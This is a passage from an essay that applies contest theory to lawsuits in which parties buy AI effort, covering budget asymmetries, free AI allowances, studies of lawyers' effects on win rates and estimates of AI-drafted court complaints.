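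The objection that matters most for Zuckerberg's argument is that effort can be useful. Corchón lets the prize grow with the rivals' combined effort. Suppose a unit of effort costs $1 and adds 20 cents to a prize that starts at $100,000. With r = 1, each of two equal sides spends $31,250 and the prize grows to $112,500. If the price of effort halves, each side spends more, about $41,700, and the prize grows to about $133,300. Yet at either price each side can expect to gain $25,000, the same as when effort was useless. The rivals compete away all the value they add, so only outsiders can benefit from it, such as patients who get a better drug.

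Traders compete by buying computing power to find patterns in prices before their rivals do. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) shows that if the traders are all alike, nobody gets ahead, they all still pay for the computing power, and the patterns stop working sooner. A planner acting for all of them would cancel the spending unless it led to new discoveries.

In court, effort is useful when it helps the judge learn something true about the case, and cheaper AI doesn't guarantee more useful effort. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) examines this question for academic journals, where authors divide their effort between research and presentation. If AI makes only presentation easier, and the two compete for authors' time, authors do less research. If AI also reduces that competition, they may do more. Similarly, a litigant who uses AI only to write longer briefs may spend less time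 looking for evidence, while one who uses it to search a million emails may find the message that shows who is right.

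## When one side can spend more than the other

The rivals in the last section had the same AI, the same prices and the same amount to win. In the basic model, making one of them richer doesn't change what either spends. Each side weighs the cost of more effort against how much it would raise the chance of winning, and its wealth affects neither. A landlord with $10 million and a tenant with $30,000 in savings, each with $100,000 at stake, would both spend $25,000.

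Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, studied contests in which a dollar matters less to richer people. A rich person gives up a dollar more easily but also gains less from winning one. When people spend money to win money, these two effects cancel out if a person's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth. Under other assumptions, the richer side spends more. When people compete for money with their own time and energy, the richer side makes less effort.

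AI may therefore take away an advantage that poorer people used to have. A tenant short of cash could make up for it by spending evenings in a law library, which the landlord was less willing to do. If the landlord can pay an AI to do the same research, the tenant's willingness to put in the hours counts for less.

Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2020), in *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, tested whether a larger budget changes how much people bid in a contest. Groups of three students competed for a prize of 180 points, and theory predicted that each would bid 40 whatever the budget. Students with 90 points to spend bid 46 on average, those with 180 bid 70, and those with 540 bid 46, probably because students with more money cared less about winning. When the researchers kept the budget at 180 but added a fixed payment that students couldn't bid, bids fell to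 about the level of the 540-point group. Everyone in a group had the same budget, so the experiment doesn't show how a rich contestant behaves against a poor one, but it does count against the idea that people with more money always spend more.

### Stakes, prices and skill

Four things do tilt the contest: a bigger stake, cheaper effort, better skills or data, and a rival who runs out of money.

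Suppose the two sides have different stakes, V_A and V_B. If a side with a chance p of winning spends 1% more, its chance rises by about r × p × (1 − p) percentage points. This number is the same for both sides, because one side's p is the other's 1 − p. Each side keeps spending until its total equals r × p × (1 − p) times its own stake. Their spending is therefore in the same ratio as their stakes, and by Tullock's formula A's odds of winning are V_Aʳ to V_Bʳ.

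For example, a customer disputes a $10,000 charge, and the company values winning at $90,000 because it expects a defeat to bring a stream of similar claims. With r = 1, the company spends $8,100 and the customer spends $900, which gives the company nine-to-one odds of winning. The customer's 10% chance of $10,000 is worth $1,000, for an expected gain of $100 after the $900 spent. Spending any other amount would reduce that gain, so even a customer with plenty of money has no reason to spend more. If r were one half, the company's odds would be three to one.

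*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) analyzes rivals who fight several battles at once and have different costs per unit of effort. When both have the same stake, they spend the same amount of money in every battle, so the side with the lower cost gets more effort. With r = 1, a company that gets a 20% volume discount wins about 56% of the time. If its model does twice as much useful work per dollar, it wins 67% of the time, and if ten times as much, 91%. In a $100,000 dispute with the tenfold gap, each side spends only about $8,300, because spending more would gain either side little.

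*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) writes a side's expected gain as its stake times its share of the total effort, minus its unit cost times its own effort. The stake and unit cost affect how much effort a side chooses only through their ratio, so multiplying the stake by nine has the same effect as cutting the price of tokens to a ninth.

Skills and data also let a side get more out of each token, which has the same effect as a discount. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people learn to direct agents in plain language. A lack of data may be harder to fix. An employer sued by a dismissed worker can have its agents compare every dismissal in the past ten years, while the worker's agents can search only the records that the employer hands over.

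*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of advantage "strength" and the size of the stake "motivation". It reviews earlier work, including a result that greater strength can offset a rival's greater motivation. In the $10,000 dispute, the customer would need to get nine times as much out of each token as the company does to have even odds.

### When one side runs out of money

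In the cases above, the weaker side could spend more but chooses not to. Under a budget limit, it can't spend as much as it would like.

Let the poorer side have T tokens in all, either free or as many as it can afford. Each token costs c, and the richer side uses y of them. With r = 1, the richer side's expected gain is

V × y / (y + T) − c × y

One more token adds V × T / (y + T)² to the first part and c to the second. The richer side stops when these are equal, which is when y + T = √(VT/c). The poorer side's chance of winning is T / (y + T), and this comes to

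√(cT / V)

Here cT is what the poorer side's tokens would cost at the market price. The formula applies while cT is below a quarter of the stake. When cT reaches a quarter of the stake, the poorer side has as many tokens as an equal rival would choose to buy, and the odds are even.

The table shows the results for a stake of $100,000.

| Value of the poorer side's tokens | Its chance of winning | Value of the richer side's tokens | Both together |
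|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3.2% | $3,100 | $3,200 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| $6,000 | 24.5% | $18,500 | $24,500 |
| $25,000 | 50% | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Against a rival with $1,000, the richer side can expect a net gain of $81,000 by spending $9,000. If it spent $25,000, its chance of winning would rise to 96%, but its expected gain would fall to about $71,000. So even a side with unlimited money would accept some risk of losing, because the last few points of probability cost more than they are worth.

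The odds depend heavily on r, the contest's decisiveness. A side with $1,000 has about a 3% chance instead of 10% when r = 2, and about 25% when r = 0.5.

*Asymmetric contests with liquidity constraints* finds that when the side with the smaller stake has a limited budget, tightening the limit can raise its profit. Suppose the customer with the $10,000 dispute can spend only $278 and the company knows it. Because the customer can't escalate, the company cuts its spending from $8,100 to about $4,700. The customer's chance of winning falls from 10% to 5.6%, but the expected net gain rises from $100 to $278. A customer who wants to be proved right doesn't benefit, since the chance of winning is lower.

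### What a free allowance is worth

The square root in the formula supports Zuckerberg's argument at first, because the first tokens improve the odds the most. In a $100,000 dispute, someone with no AI and no other effort has no chance under Tullock's formula, and $1,000 worth of free tokens gives them a 10% chance. The next $5,000 worth adds 14.5 percentage points, and reaching 50% takes another $19,000. So even a modest free tier can greatly improve the position of people who now have nothing. Giving the richer side the same allowance doesn't change the odds, since it would buy fewer tokens and end up with the same total.

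But a fixed allowance equalizes only small contests. A side given $1,000 worth of tokens has a 50% chance of winning when the stake is $4,000, about 32% when it is $10,000 and 3% when it is $1 million. The allowance must be worth a quarter of the stake to make the odds even.

The formula uses the richer side's stake because the formula is derived from that side's decision about how much to buy. In the dispute over the $10,000 charge, even odds would take tokens worth $22,500, which is a quarter of the company's $90,000 stake and more than twice what the customer could win.

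Real free tiers are far smaller. The blog estimate of Claude's free allowance given earlier, 1.8 million to 6 million tokens a month, would cost $86 to $288 a year at Sonnet 5.5's list price. If only tokens mattered and both sides used Sonnet, a year of free use would give the free user a 3% to 5% chance of winning a $100,000 dispute and a 29% to 50% chance of winning a $1,000 one.

Falling prices reduce the value of a free allowance that is fixed in tokens. If the price of tokens drops tenfold, the allowance is worth $100 instead of $1,000, and the poorer side's chance of winning the $100,000 dispute falls from 10% to about 3%. The richer side spends about a third as much as before and gets more than three times as many tokens. If the poorer side has $1,000 in cash instead, it can also buy ten times as many tokens at the new price, and its chance stays at 10%.

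AI companies can prevent this by raising the allowance as prices fall or by giving free users a better model, because the outcome depends on how much work the AI does. OpenAI did something like this when it lifted its cap on everyday messages. If the allowance had not grown, the fall in Opus prices since August 2025 would have cut a 10% chance of winning to about 5%.

In the table, a closer contest also costs more. The two sides together use $10,000 worth of tokens when the poorer one has $1,000, and $50,000 worth when they are equal. If the poorer side pays for its own tokens, moving from a 10% chance of winning to an even chance raises its expected net gain by $16,000, from $9,000 to $25,000. The richer side's expected net gain falls by $56,000, and the $40,000 difference goes to whoever sells the tokens. Someone who cares only about the parties' combined wealth would prefer the lopsided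 contest.

A court has other aims, though. Economists who study contests often count it as a loss when the prize goes to the side that values it less, which Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call misallocation. By that measure, the customer in the $10,000 dispute should lose even if the charge was illegal. But the extra $40,000 of effort may be worthwhile if it helps a judge see that the poorer party is right.

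Unequal contests aren't always cheaper, either. If the company in the customer's dispute also had only $10,000 at stake, each side would spend $2,500, for a total of $5,000. Raising the company's stake to $90,000 makes the odds nine to one in its favor and raises the total to $9,000. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, show that in models like this one, inequality can raise or lower total spending depending on how it comes about and what one holds fixed.

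A higher r means more spending in equal contests, but budget limits can reverse this result too. Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, found that a lower r can waste more of the prize. In the $100,000 dispute against a rival with $1,000, the two sides together spend about $6,700 at r = 2 and $10,000 at r = 1. The same spending lead counts for more at r = 2, so the richer side needs less money to get the advantage it wants.

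### Giving up

Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for a weaker side cutting its effort because it faces a stronger one. Nti, in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, proved that in a Tullock contest, the favorite spends more and the underdog less when the favorite's stake rises, while both spend more when the underdog's stake rises.

The effect is strongest in an all-pay auction, where the higher bid always wins. Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* analyzes two lobbyists who value winning at different amounts, V_A for the stronger and V_B for the weaker. The weaker one wins with probability V_B / (2V_A) and often doesn't bid at all.

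With stakes of $100,000 and $50,000, the weaker side would never bid more than $50,000. The stronger side could therefore bid $50,000, win for certain and gain $50,000. It will risk a lower bid only if it expects to gain as much, which requires the weaker side to bid nothing half the time. The other half of the time, each side bids a random amount between zero and $50,000 and is equally likely to win, so the weaker side wins 25% of the time overall. The customer in the $10,000 dispute, facing a company with $90,000 at stake, would bid nothing 89% of the time and win about 6%.

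Weak parties who could fight may settle instead. In the Tullock version of that dispute, fighting is worth only $100 to the customer, who should accept any offer above that. The company would pay up to $17,100 to avoid the fight, which is the $8,100 it would spend plus an expected loss of $9,000 from a 10% risk of losing $90,000. This assumes that the settlement would stay private and not encourage other claims. Where they settle in that range depends on bargaining skill, which an AI agent may also supply.

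Some theory points the other way. In Hirshleifer's "paradox of power", a poorer side that can either produce things or fight over them may put more into fighting and end up with a larger share than its wealth would suggest. Baik and colleagues cite a later experiment that supports this. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, argue that several standard results depend on the formula chosen for the contest. In the usual lottery model, a leader's extra effort always makes the trailing side's effort less effective. In their model, the leader's extra effort can also make the trailing side's effort more effective, as might happen in court when a company's long expert report gives the opponent's AI specific claims to rebut.

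### Evidence from unequal contests

Laboratory experiments mostly support the theory. Sheremeta reports that weaker players reduce their effort against stronger ones in lottery contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments. When rivals compete on several fronts, players with smaller budgets abandon some and concentrate on the others. A litigant with few tokens could do the same by arguing one point well and dropping the rest.

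But people don't give up as consistently as the equations suggest. *Inequality and competitive effort* (2021) compared several kinds of inequality in the laboratory and found that unequal ability made disadvantaged players unusually aggressive. When the researchers varied the gap, those players either gave up or matched their opponents. The researchers attributed this to a desire to win.

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), participants bid in two stages and received information about their rival's earlier bid. A rival's head start lowered later bids only once it was fairly large, and by less than theory predicted. People who had already spent more also tended to keep spending, especially those who were behind. A tenant who has spent $5,000 on a losing case may therefore continue when, in theory, they should stop.

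Outside the laboratory, *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) studied 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. Because the draw was partly random, the study could separate the effect of a skill gap from the effect of skill itself. As the gap grew, the weaker player threw worse, as expected, but the stronger player threw slightly better rather than easing off. Favorites therefore won more often than their skill alone would explain. A head start for the weaker player improved that player's performance without hurting the favorite's.

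Brox and Goller offer two explanations for the favorites' results in darts, nerves in a close match and dread of losing to a much weaker opponent. Neither may apply to a company choosing how many tokens to buy. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies of other sports, in which a star's presence made rivals perform worse in golf and chess but better in sprinting and swimming. The evidence supports the prediction that the disadvantaged side loses more often. It is much less certain that this side also saves money by giving up, and none of these studies tested effort bought from an AI company.

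### When more AI stops helping

All these calculations assume that another token always helps a little. If there is a ceiling, most of the conclusions change.

Suppose that in the $100,000 dispute, tokens beyond the first $3,000 worth are useless. Against a rival with $1,000 worth, the richer side stops at $3,000 instead of $9,000, and the rival's chance rises from 10% to 25%. If the free allowance is worth $3,000, the odds are even and neither side gains by buying more.

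With a ceiling, the allowance no longer has to grow with the stake. Falling token prices do no harm either, because the ceiling is an amount of work, which cheaper tokens don't raise. The conflict between fairness and waste also disappears in this example, since even odds cost the two sides $6,000 worth of tokens with the ceiling, compared with $50,000 without it.

A ceiling can still raise spending if it is high. Che and Gale analyzed a legal cap on lobbying contributions, but the same mathematics applies if money stops helping beyond some point. In an all-pay auction with stakes of $100,000 and $50,000, the two sides together spend $37,500 on average when there is no ceiling. With a ceiling of $24,000, both bid the full amount, for a total of $48,000 and even odds. The stronger side can no longer deter the weaker one by threatening to bid more, so the weaker one always bids. A ceiling below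 $18,750 also makes the odds even, but lowers the total.

How often such ceilings exist is an empirical question. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding near-identical agents brought sharply diminishing returns because their work overlapped. Teams that mixed models, tools and roles kept improving for longer as they grew, and a richer side can pay for that variety. In a lawsuit, the ceiling probably depends more on how much there is to read than on the amount at stake. A $5 million dispute over one contract clause may have a lower ceiling than a $50,000 dispute over three years of building work.

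The richer side can also raise the ceiling by adding claims, documents and requests until the free allowance no longer covers a proper reply. The case for equal access is therefore strongest where the record is short and neither side can lengthen it.

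## Whether the better-funded side wins lawsuits

Unlike the contests in the last two sections, a lawsuit usually has a right answer, because one side has the better case in fact and law and the court is supposed to find out which. How often the richer side wins depends on how far money can overcome that advantage.

### Adding the merits to the formula

Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* models a judge who weighs the plaintiff's arguments against the defendant's. The merits are measured as the number of arguments for or against the plaintiff before anyone does any research. A random term represents judicial bias and luck. The plaintiff wins if its arguments plus the merits outweigh the defendant's arguments plus the random term.

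Suppose each doubling of a side's spending produces the same number of extra arguments, and the random term follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The judge's rule then becomes Tullock's formula with an extra factor for the merits:

odds of winning = odds on the merits × (own spending ÷ other side's spending)ʳ

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A party's odds on the merits are the odds it would have if both sides spent the same. For the plaintiff, *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* (Farmer and Pecorino, 1999) gives these odds as e^M, where M is the strength of the plaintiff's case and is zero when the case is even. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) gives them as F/(1 − F), where F is the defendant's degree of fault on a scale from 0 to 1.

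A party with a 30% chance of winning on the merits has odds of 3 to 7. If it outspends its rival nine to one and r = 1, the lead multiplies those odds by nine, to 27 to 7, and the party wins 79% of the time. If r = 0.5, the lead multiplies the odds by only three, the square root of nine, so they become 9 to 7 and the party wins 56% of the time. If r = 0.25, it wins 43% of the time. The next table adds a larger lead.

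| Spending lead of the side with the 30% case | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 9 to 1 | 43% | 56% | 79% |
| 100 to 1 | 58% | 81% | 98% |

A party outspent nine to one needs a 90% case to have an even chance of winning if r = 1, but only a 63% case if r = 0.25.

Two sides with the same stake and enough money would spend the same amount, however strong their cases. *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) derives this result and shows that the odds then depend on the merits and on how sure the court must be before it finds for the plaintiff. In a $100,000 dispute where one side has a 30% chance on the merits and r = 1, each side spends $21,000, and the weaker case still wins 30% of the time. The value of r affects who wins only when spending is unequal. The company with $90,000 at stake in the earlier example would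 outspend its customer nine to one even if it had the worse case.

Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, doubt that money can make winning in court nearly certain. In their model, each side can turn some of its opponent's arguments against it, and the share it can turn is larger when those arguments are weaker. Suppose 55% of the plaintiff's arguments and 95% of the defendant's are solid. With equal spending, the plaintiff wins 30% of the time. Outspending the defendant nine to one raises that to 50%, but no amount of money raises it above 55%. The merits therefore limit the plaintiff's chance of winning, whereas under the ratio formula a large enough lead in spending can overcome any weakness.

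Countries where the loser pays both sides' legal costs provide weak evidence that r is low. Losing is more expensive there, which gives both sides a reason to spend more. Osório and Luppi cite Farmer and Pecorino's finding that under the ratio formula, cases reach trial in such countries only if r is below one half. At r = 0.5, two evenly matched sides would each spend half the amount in dispute, and the plaintiff would expect to gain nothing by going to trial. Trials do take place in these countries, so either r is below one half or the formula leaves something out. The evidence is weak because the formula does leave things out, such as the possibility that the winner recovers only part of its costs.

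### Having a lawyer at all

Researchers seldom know what each side spent, but they often know whether it had a lawyer. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, studies 814 wage disputes between New Jersey's public employers and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. In each dispute, an arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. The paper compares the results with other researchers' figures on fired workers' grievances, court claims that went to arbitration in Pittsburgh, and child custody in California.

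| Outcome | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the other side has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer wins a wage dispute | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Union wins a grievance over a firing | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Share of the claim awarded to the plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In all four settings, a side did much better when only it had a lawyer. In three of them, the result with lawyers on both sides was within eight points of the result with no lawyers. In the custody cases the gap was ten points, but fathers who hired a lawyer may have been the ones who wanted custody.

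Hiring lawyers in New Jersey police pay disputes resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A permanent 1% raise for one officer was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000, and hiring a lawyer moved the expected award by more than 2%. Legal fees were typically about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer, so a lawyer paid off even in a dispute over five or ten officers' pay. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978, and by the mid-1990s each side had one about 90% of the time.

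The plaintiff's position was slightly different in Pittsburgh, where a plaintiff had no reason to hire a lawyer first but a strong reason to hire one if the defendant did. When the defendant had no lawyer, a plaintiff who paid a lawyer a third of the award kept 55% of the claim, compared with 60% for a plaintiff without a lawyer. When the defendant had a lawyer, the plaintiff kept 43% with a lawyer and 24% without.

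The New Jersey figures allow a rough estimate of r. When both sides had lawyers, the employer may have spent three times as much as the union, yet it won 45% of the time, compared with 41% when neither side had one. Its odds of winning were therefore about 1.2 times as high, which implies an r of about 0.15. Only 61 cases had no lawyers, so the true r could be as high as about 0.6. But an r of 1 would have given the employer a win rate of about 68%. The estimate assumes that the cases were equally strong in both groups and that employers spent three times as much. If they spent less, r could be higher.

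Lawyers may also turn down weak cases, which would make them look more effective than they are. Ashenfelter and colleagues consider this less of a problem in wage disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. It is more of a problem in disputes about past events. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, claims in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026) that representation cuts a person's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points, but he names no study. If the number comes from comparing immigrants who found lawyers with those who didn't, part of the gap may come from lawyers choosing stronger cases.

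Randomized trials avoid this problem by offering lawyers to some people at random. Ashenfelter and colleagues summarize three such trials. Seron and colleagues (2001) found that tenants who received the offer had significantly fewer bad outcomes in court than those who did not. Stapleton and Teitelbaum (1972) found a significant benefit for juveniles accused of delinquency. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) found only a modest improvement in appeals to state administrative law judges. These hearings are often informal, and the judge may question people directly, which would leave a lawyer less to add. These trials can understate the effect of having a lawyer, because some people turn down the offer and some who were not offered a lawyer find one elsewhere.

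The evidence on having a lawyer at all supports Zuckerberg's argument, because a free AI model would mostly help people who now have no lawyer. If the model did everything a lawyer does, a New Jersey employer without a lawyer would have had about a 45% chance of winning against a union with one, up from 19%. A tenant who wouldn't otherwise know which defense to raise could gain even more.

### Having a better or more expensive lawyer

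In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter published "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead". The article was so influential that it became the subject of a conference, which *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer introduces. Galanter's *Afterword* defines "one-shotters" as those who go to court only occasionally and "repeat players" as those who fight many similar cases over time. A tenant is usually a one-shotter, and a large landlord or insurance company is a repeat player.

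A repeat player can spread the cost of expertise over hundreds of cases. It can also settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones that could establish a favorable rule. Such a rule is worth more to it than the money in any one case. In contest theory terms, it has more at stake and a lower cost of effort than a one-time litigant.

*A Classic at 25* (1999) reviewed the work that Galanter's article had inspired over 25 years and concluded that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead there. The "haves" clearly do better in society generally, but that could be because of the laws themselves or what happens outside court.

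*High-Volume Plaintiff-Side Counsel and Single-Appearance Eviction Cases in Philadelphia* (2026) tested one form of repeat playing, the use of specialist lawyers who handle landlords' cases in bulk. It compared cases brought by the same landlord over the same property, some with specialists and some with other lawyers. Specialists were no more likely to win a judgment. Tenants facing specialists defaulted 0.9 percentage points more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The court issued writs, the orders that let an eviction go ahead, 3.2 points less often when the landlord had a specialist. Landlords are very likely to win undefended cases with any lawyer, so these results are weak evidence about whether a specialist would help against a tenant who fought back.

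A law firm's fame is a poor guide to how often it wins in federal court. *Data-Driven Law Firm Rankings to Reduce Information Asymmetry in Legal Disputes* (Mojon, Mahari and Lera, 2024) analyzed 60,540 civil suits as matches between law firms. It scored each firm's skill from its wins and losses, adjusting for the fact that defendants win 70% to 86% of these cases, depending on the type. The chance that one firm beats another depends on the difference in their scores, as in Katz's rule but with skill in place of spending.

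Mojon and colleagues found almost no correlation between these scores and three popular rankings based on prestige, size and revenue. According to Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn't Enough*, the skill scores predicted the winner about 60% of the time. So firms seem to differ in quality, but clients can't find the good ones by looking for the biggest names. The comparison covers only ranked firms, most of which are probably expensive, so it doesn't show whether a $1,000-an-hour firm beats a $200-an-hour lawyer.

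Costa's *The "Stars" of Billion-Dollar Lawsuits* summarizes a study of more than 35,000 American corporate lawsuits from 1970 to 2020. The ten most successful plaintiffs' firms won 8% more compensation on average than other firms. However, insurance coverage and case features predict over 80% of these firms' performance, which suggests that they attract the best cases. On a $20 million case, the extra 8% would be $1.6 million, but the top firms' higher fees would take about $1.2 million of it.

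Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used a machine-learning model and data from 102,721 cases to forecast the outcomes of civil cases in 12 states from what the parties and the court had filed so far. The strongest predictor was how earlier, similar cases had ended. The judge and the law firms, including their past win rates, added little predictive power once the model included the facts of the case. Lera and colleagues point out that good lawyers may already have shaped the filings used by the model. Even so, the finding is consistent with a low r among parties who already have lawyers.

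### Cases that don't reach a verdict

Most of this evidence comes from lawsuits that ended in a decision, so it leaves out disputes that settled or never became lawsuits. In Lera and colleagues' data, 34% of cases ended in settlement, and the database of published opinions that Mojon and colleagues used excludes settlements.

In the best-known account, by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, parties go to trial when the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose, and the difference is greater than what they would save by settling. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and expects to win 70% of the time, while the defendant puts the chance at 40%. If a trial costs each side $10,000, the plaintiff won't accept less than $60,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $50,000, so they go to trial. If it costs each side $20,000, both do better by settling for any amount between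 $50,000 and $60,000. The cases left for trial tend to be close ones, in which the two sides can honestly disagree.

A rich party's advantage may therefore show up in the size of settlements rather than in its win rate. At r = 1, a plaintiff who would win 70% of the time with equal spending wins only 21% of the time when outspent nine to one. That plaintiff might settle the $100,000 claim for around $20,000 instead of $70,000, and the court would record a settlement rather than a defeat.

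Win rates also mislead because they leave out claims that nobody brings. Imagine that 100 tenants have good claims against their landlords, 80 can't afford to sue, and 15 of the other 20 win. Tenants then win 75% of the cases that reach a decision, but only 15% of tenants with good claims get anything. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1996) makes a related point using over 200,000 federal civil suits. It assumes that the cost of suing varies more among individuals than among companies, so a plaintiff's win rate depends partly on whether the plaintiff is an individual or a company.

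Win rates can make r look higher or lower than it is, because the parties choose which cases go to court. If a well-funded company settles every case it might lose and fights only weak claims, it will win most of its trials even if money buys no advantage there. If poorer parties drop their weaker cases because they can't afford to fight them, the cases they do bring will be unusually strong, and they can win often even if money matters a great deal.

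### Judges who check for themselves

The main objection to treating a lawsuit as a contest of spending is that judges and their clerks can read the statute and the precedents themselves, so a tenant with a clear defense may only have to mention it. In Katz's model, this means the merits weigh heavily and each extra argument weighs little, so r is low.

Defenders of the adversarial system also argue that each side's effort helps reveal the truth. If so, a dollar should go further for the side that is right, because that side has more evidence to find. Suppose it gets twice as much out of each dollar. If both sides spend the same, a party with a 70% case wins 77% of the time at r = 0.5 and 82% at r = 1, so a high r makes the verdict more accurate. But if the other side spends nine times as much, the party wins 52% of the time at r = 0.5 and only 34% at r = 1. The argument is strongest when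 the two sides have similar budgets, which the auction of extra compute would make less likely.

Ashenfelter and colleagues explain that Tullock preferred the continental European legal system, in which the judge leads the inquiry, because he believed the Anglo-American system makes both sides spend too much on lawyers. They add, however, that the outcome may become less random when both sides hire lawyers.

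Judges can't do much for someone who never responds to a lawsuit. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that low-value, routine claims dominate state courts, and that high-volume companies often bring them against people without lawyers. A defendant who doesn't respond usually loses by default whatever the merits, just as a side that spends nothing loses under Tullock's formula, and the judge may never look closely at the claim. For these defendants, the first hour of help matters far more than any later hour, and AI that only explained the deadline and drafted an answer could change the result.

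### Which cases reward spending

Spending matters most in close cases. Katz derives this from the judge's rule, under which one more argument is more likely to change the outcome when the two sides are nearly level. At r = 1, having twice the other side's budget raises the chance of winning from 50% to 67% in an even case, but only from 95% to 97% in a strong one.

Lera and colleagues' measure of predictability suggests which kinds of cases may be close. Tort cases, such as personal injury claims, were the easiest to predict, and cases in state courts were easier than those in federal courts. Disputes about business, intellectual property and property were the hardest, along with cases involving companies. The model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance in only about one case in twenty, and it was right at least 95% of the time in those cases.

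A case can be predictable even when the merits don't decide it. The outcome is very predictable when a debt collector sues someone who doesn't respond, or when only the landlord has a lawyer in an eviction. The merits probably limit how much extra spending helps when both sides take part, the facts are few and the courts have decided many similar cases, as with a claim for a minor injury in a car accident or a dispute over one month's rent. In such a rent dispute, a landlord who spends thirty times as much as the tenant should gain little, as long as the tenant makes the right argument.

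Money has more room to affect the outcome in patent fights, business disputes and other cases with long records and unsettled law, but it is less certain that money decides them. In the hardest cases, adding information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers did not improve Lera and colleagues' forecasts. If better lawyers reliably won these cases, the lawyers' records should have helped. They may not have helped because both companies in such disputes usually hire good lawyers, so neither has much of an advantage.

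For parties who already have lawyers, an r below one half fits the evidence better than an r of 1. Even so, a large spending lead could have a large effect. At r = 0.25, a party that would win 30% of the time at equal spending wins 58% of the time if it outspends its opponent a hundred to one. Few studies from before AI are likely to include a gap that large between two sides that were both actively contesting the case.

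## Courts where both sides use AI

No court has tested Zuckerberg's thought experiment, because no litigant yet has a superintelligent lawyer. But many litigants use weaker AI, either through their lawyers or instead of a lawyer, and researchers have begun to measure the effects.

In November 2026, Stanford researchers published an estimate of how much AI writing has reached American state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases. They examined complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four courts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. AI detectors work poorly on complaints because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard passages. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints as AI-written.

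To calibrate the detectors, the researchers needed filings that AI had certainly helped to write, so they used legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database of cases where judges caught parties citing decisions that don't exist. They then estimated how many complaints look more like those filings than like filings from before ChatGPT.

The share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that among people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. The share for lawyers' complaints was about a third, close to the overall share, so lawyers probably file most of the complaints in Santa Clara, including most of those drafted with AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026)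 reports that San Francisco's overall share was also above a third.

The researchers call their estimates conservative because people who check AI's work carefully may write complaints that look nothing like the ones that cite invented cases. The study also left out debt collection suits, which are among the most lopsided cases in American courts.

### Whether people without lawyers win more often

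The best data on results come from the federal courts. For two decades, people without lawyers made up about 11% of federal civil cases, not counting prisoners' cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number in which both sides had lawyers did not fall. Growth was strongest in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases.

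Nobody can be sure that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to it at about the same time and there is no comparison group. Shah and Levy also ran a detector on 1,600 federal complaints and found AI text in 18% of those from early 2026, compared with one complaint out of 800 from before 2023. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors flag too many non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The near-zero rate before 2023 partly answers the first objection, though most of the sample probably came from lawyers. The second suggests that the true share is higher.

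Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers clearly won less than 1% of cases that ended within six months, both before and after AI became common. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from about 20% to 23%, while outright losses fell from 19% to 13%.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints with and without signs of AI drafting, all filed after ChatGPT's release by people without lawyers. Those with signs of AI drafting cited far more legal authorities and came more often from first-time filers. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win.

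These results seem to weaken the case that a free AI lawyer makes courts fairer, but they aren't conclusive. If AI helps people draft better complaints and also draws in people with weaker claims, the two effects on the win rate can cancel out. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, points out that the cost of suing keeps out abusive claims as well as good ones.

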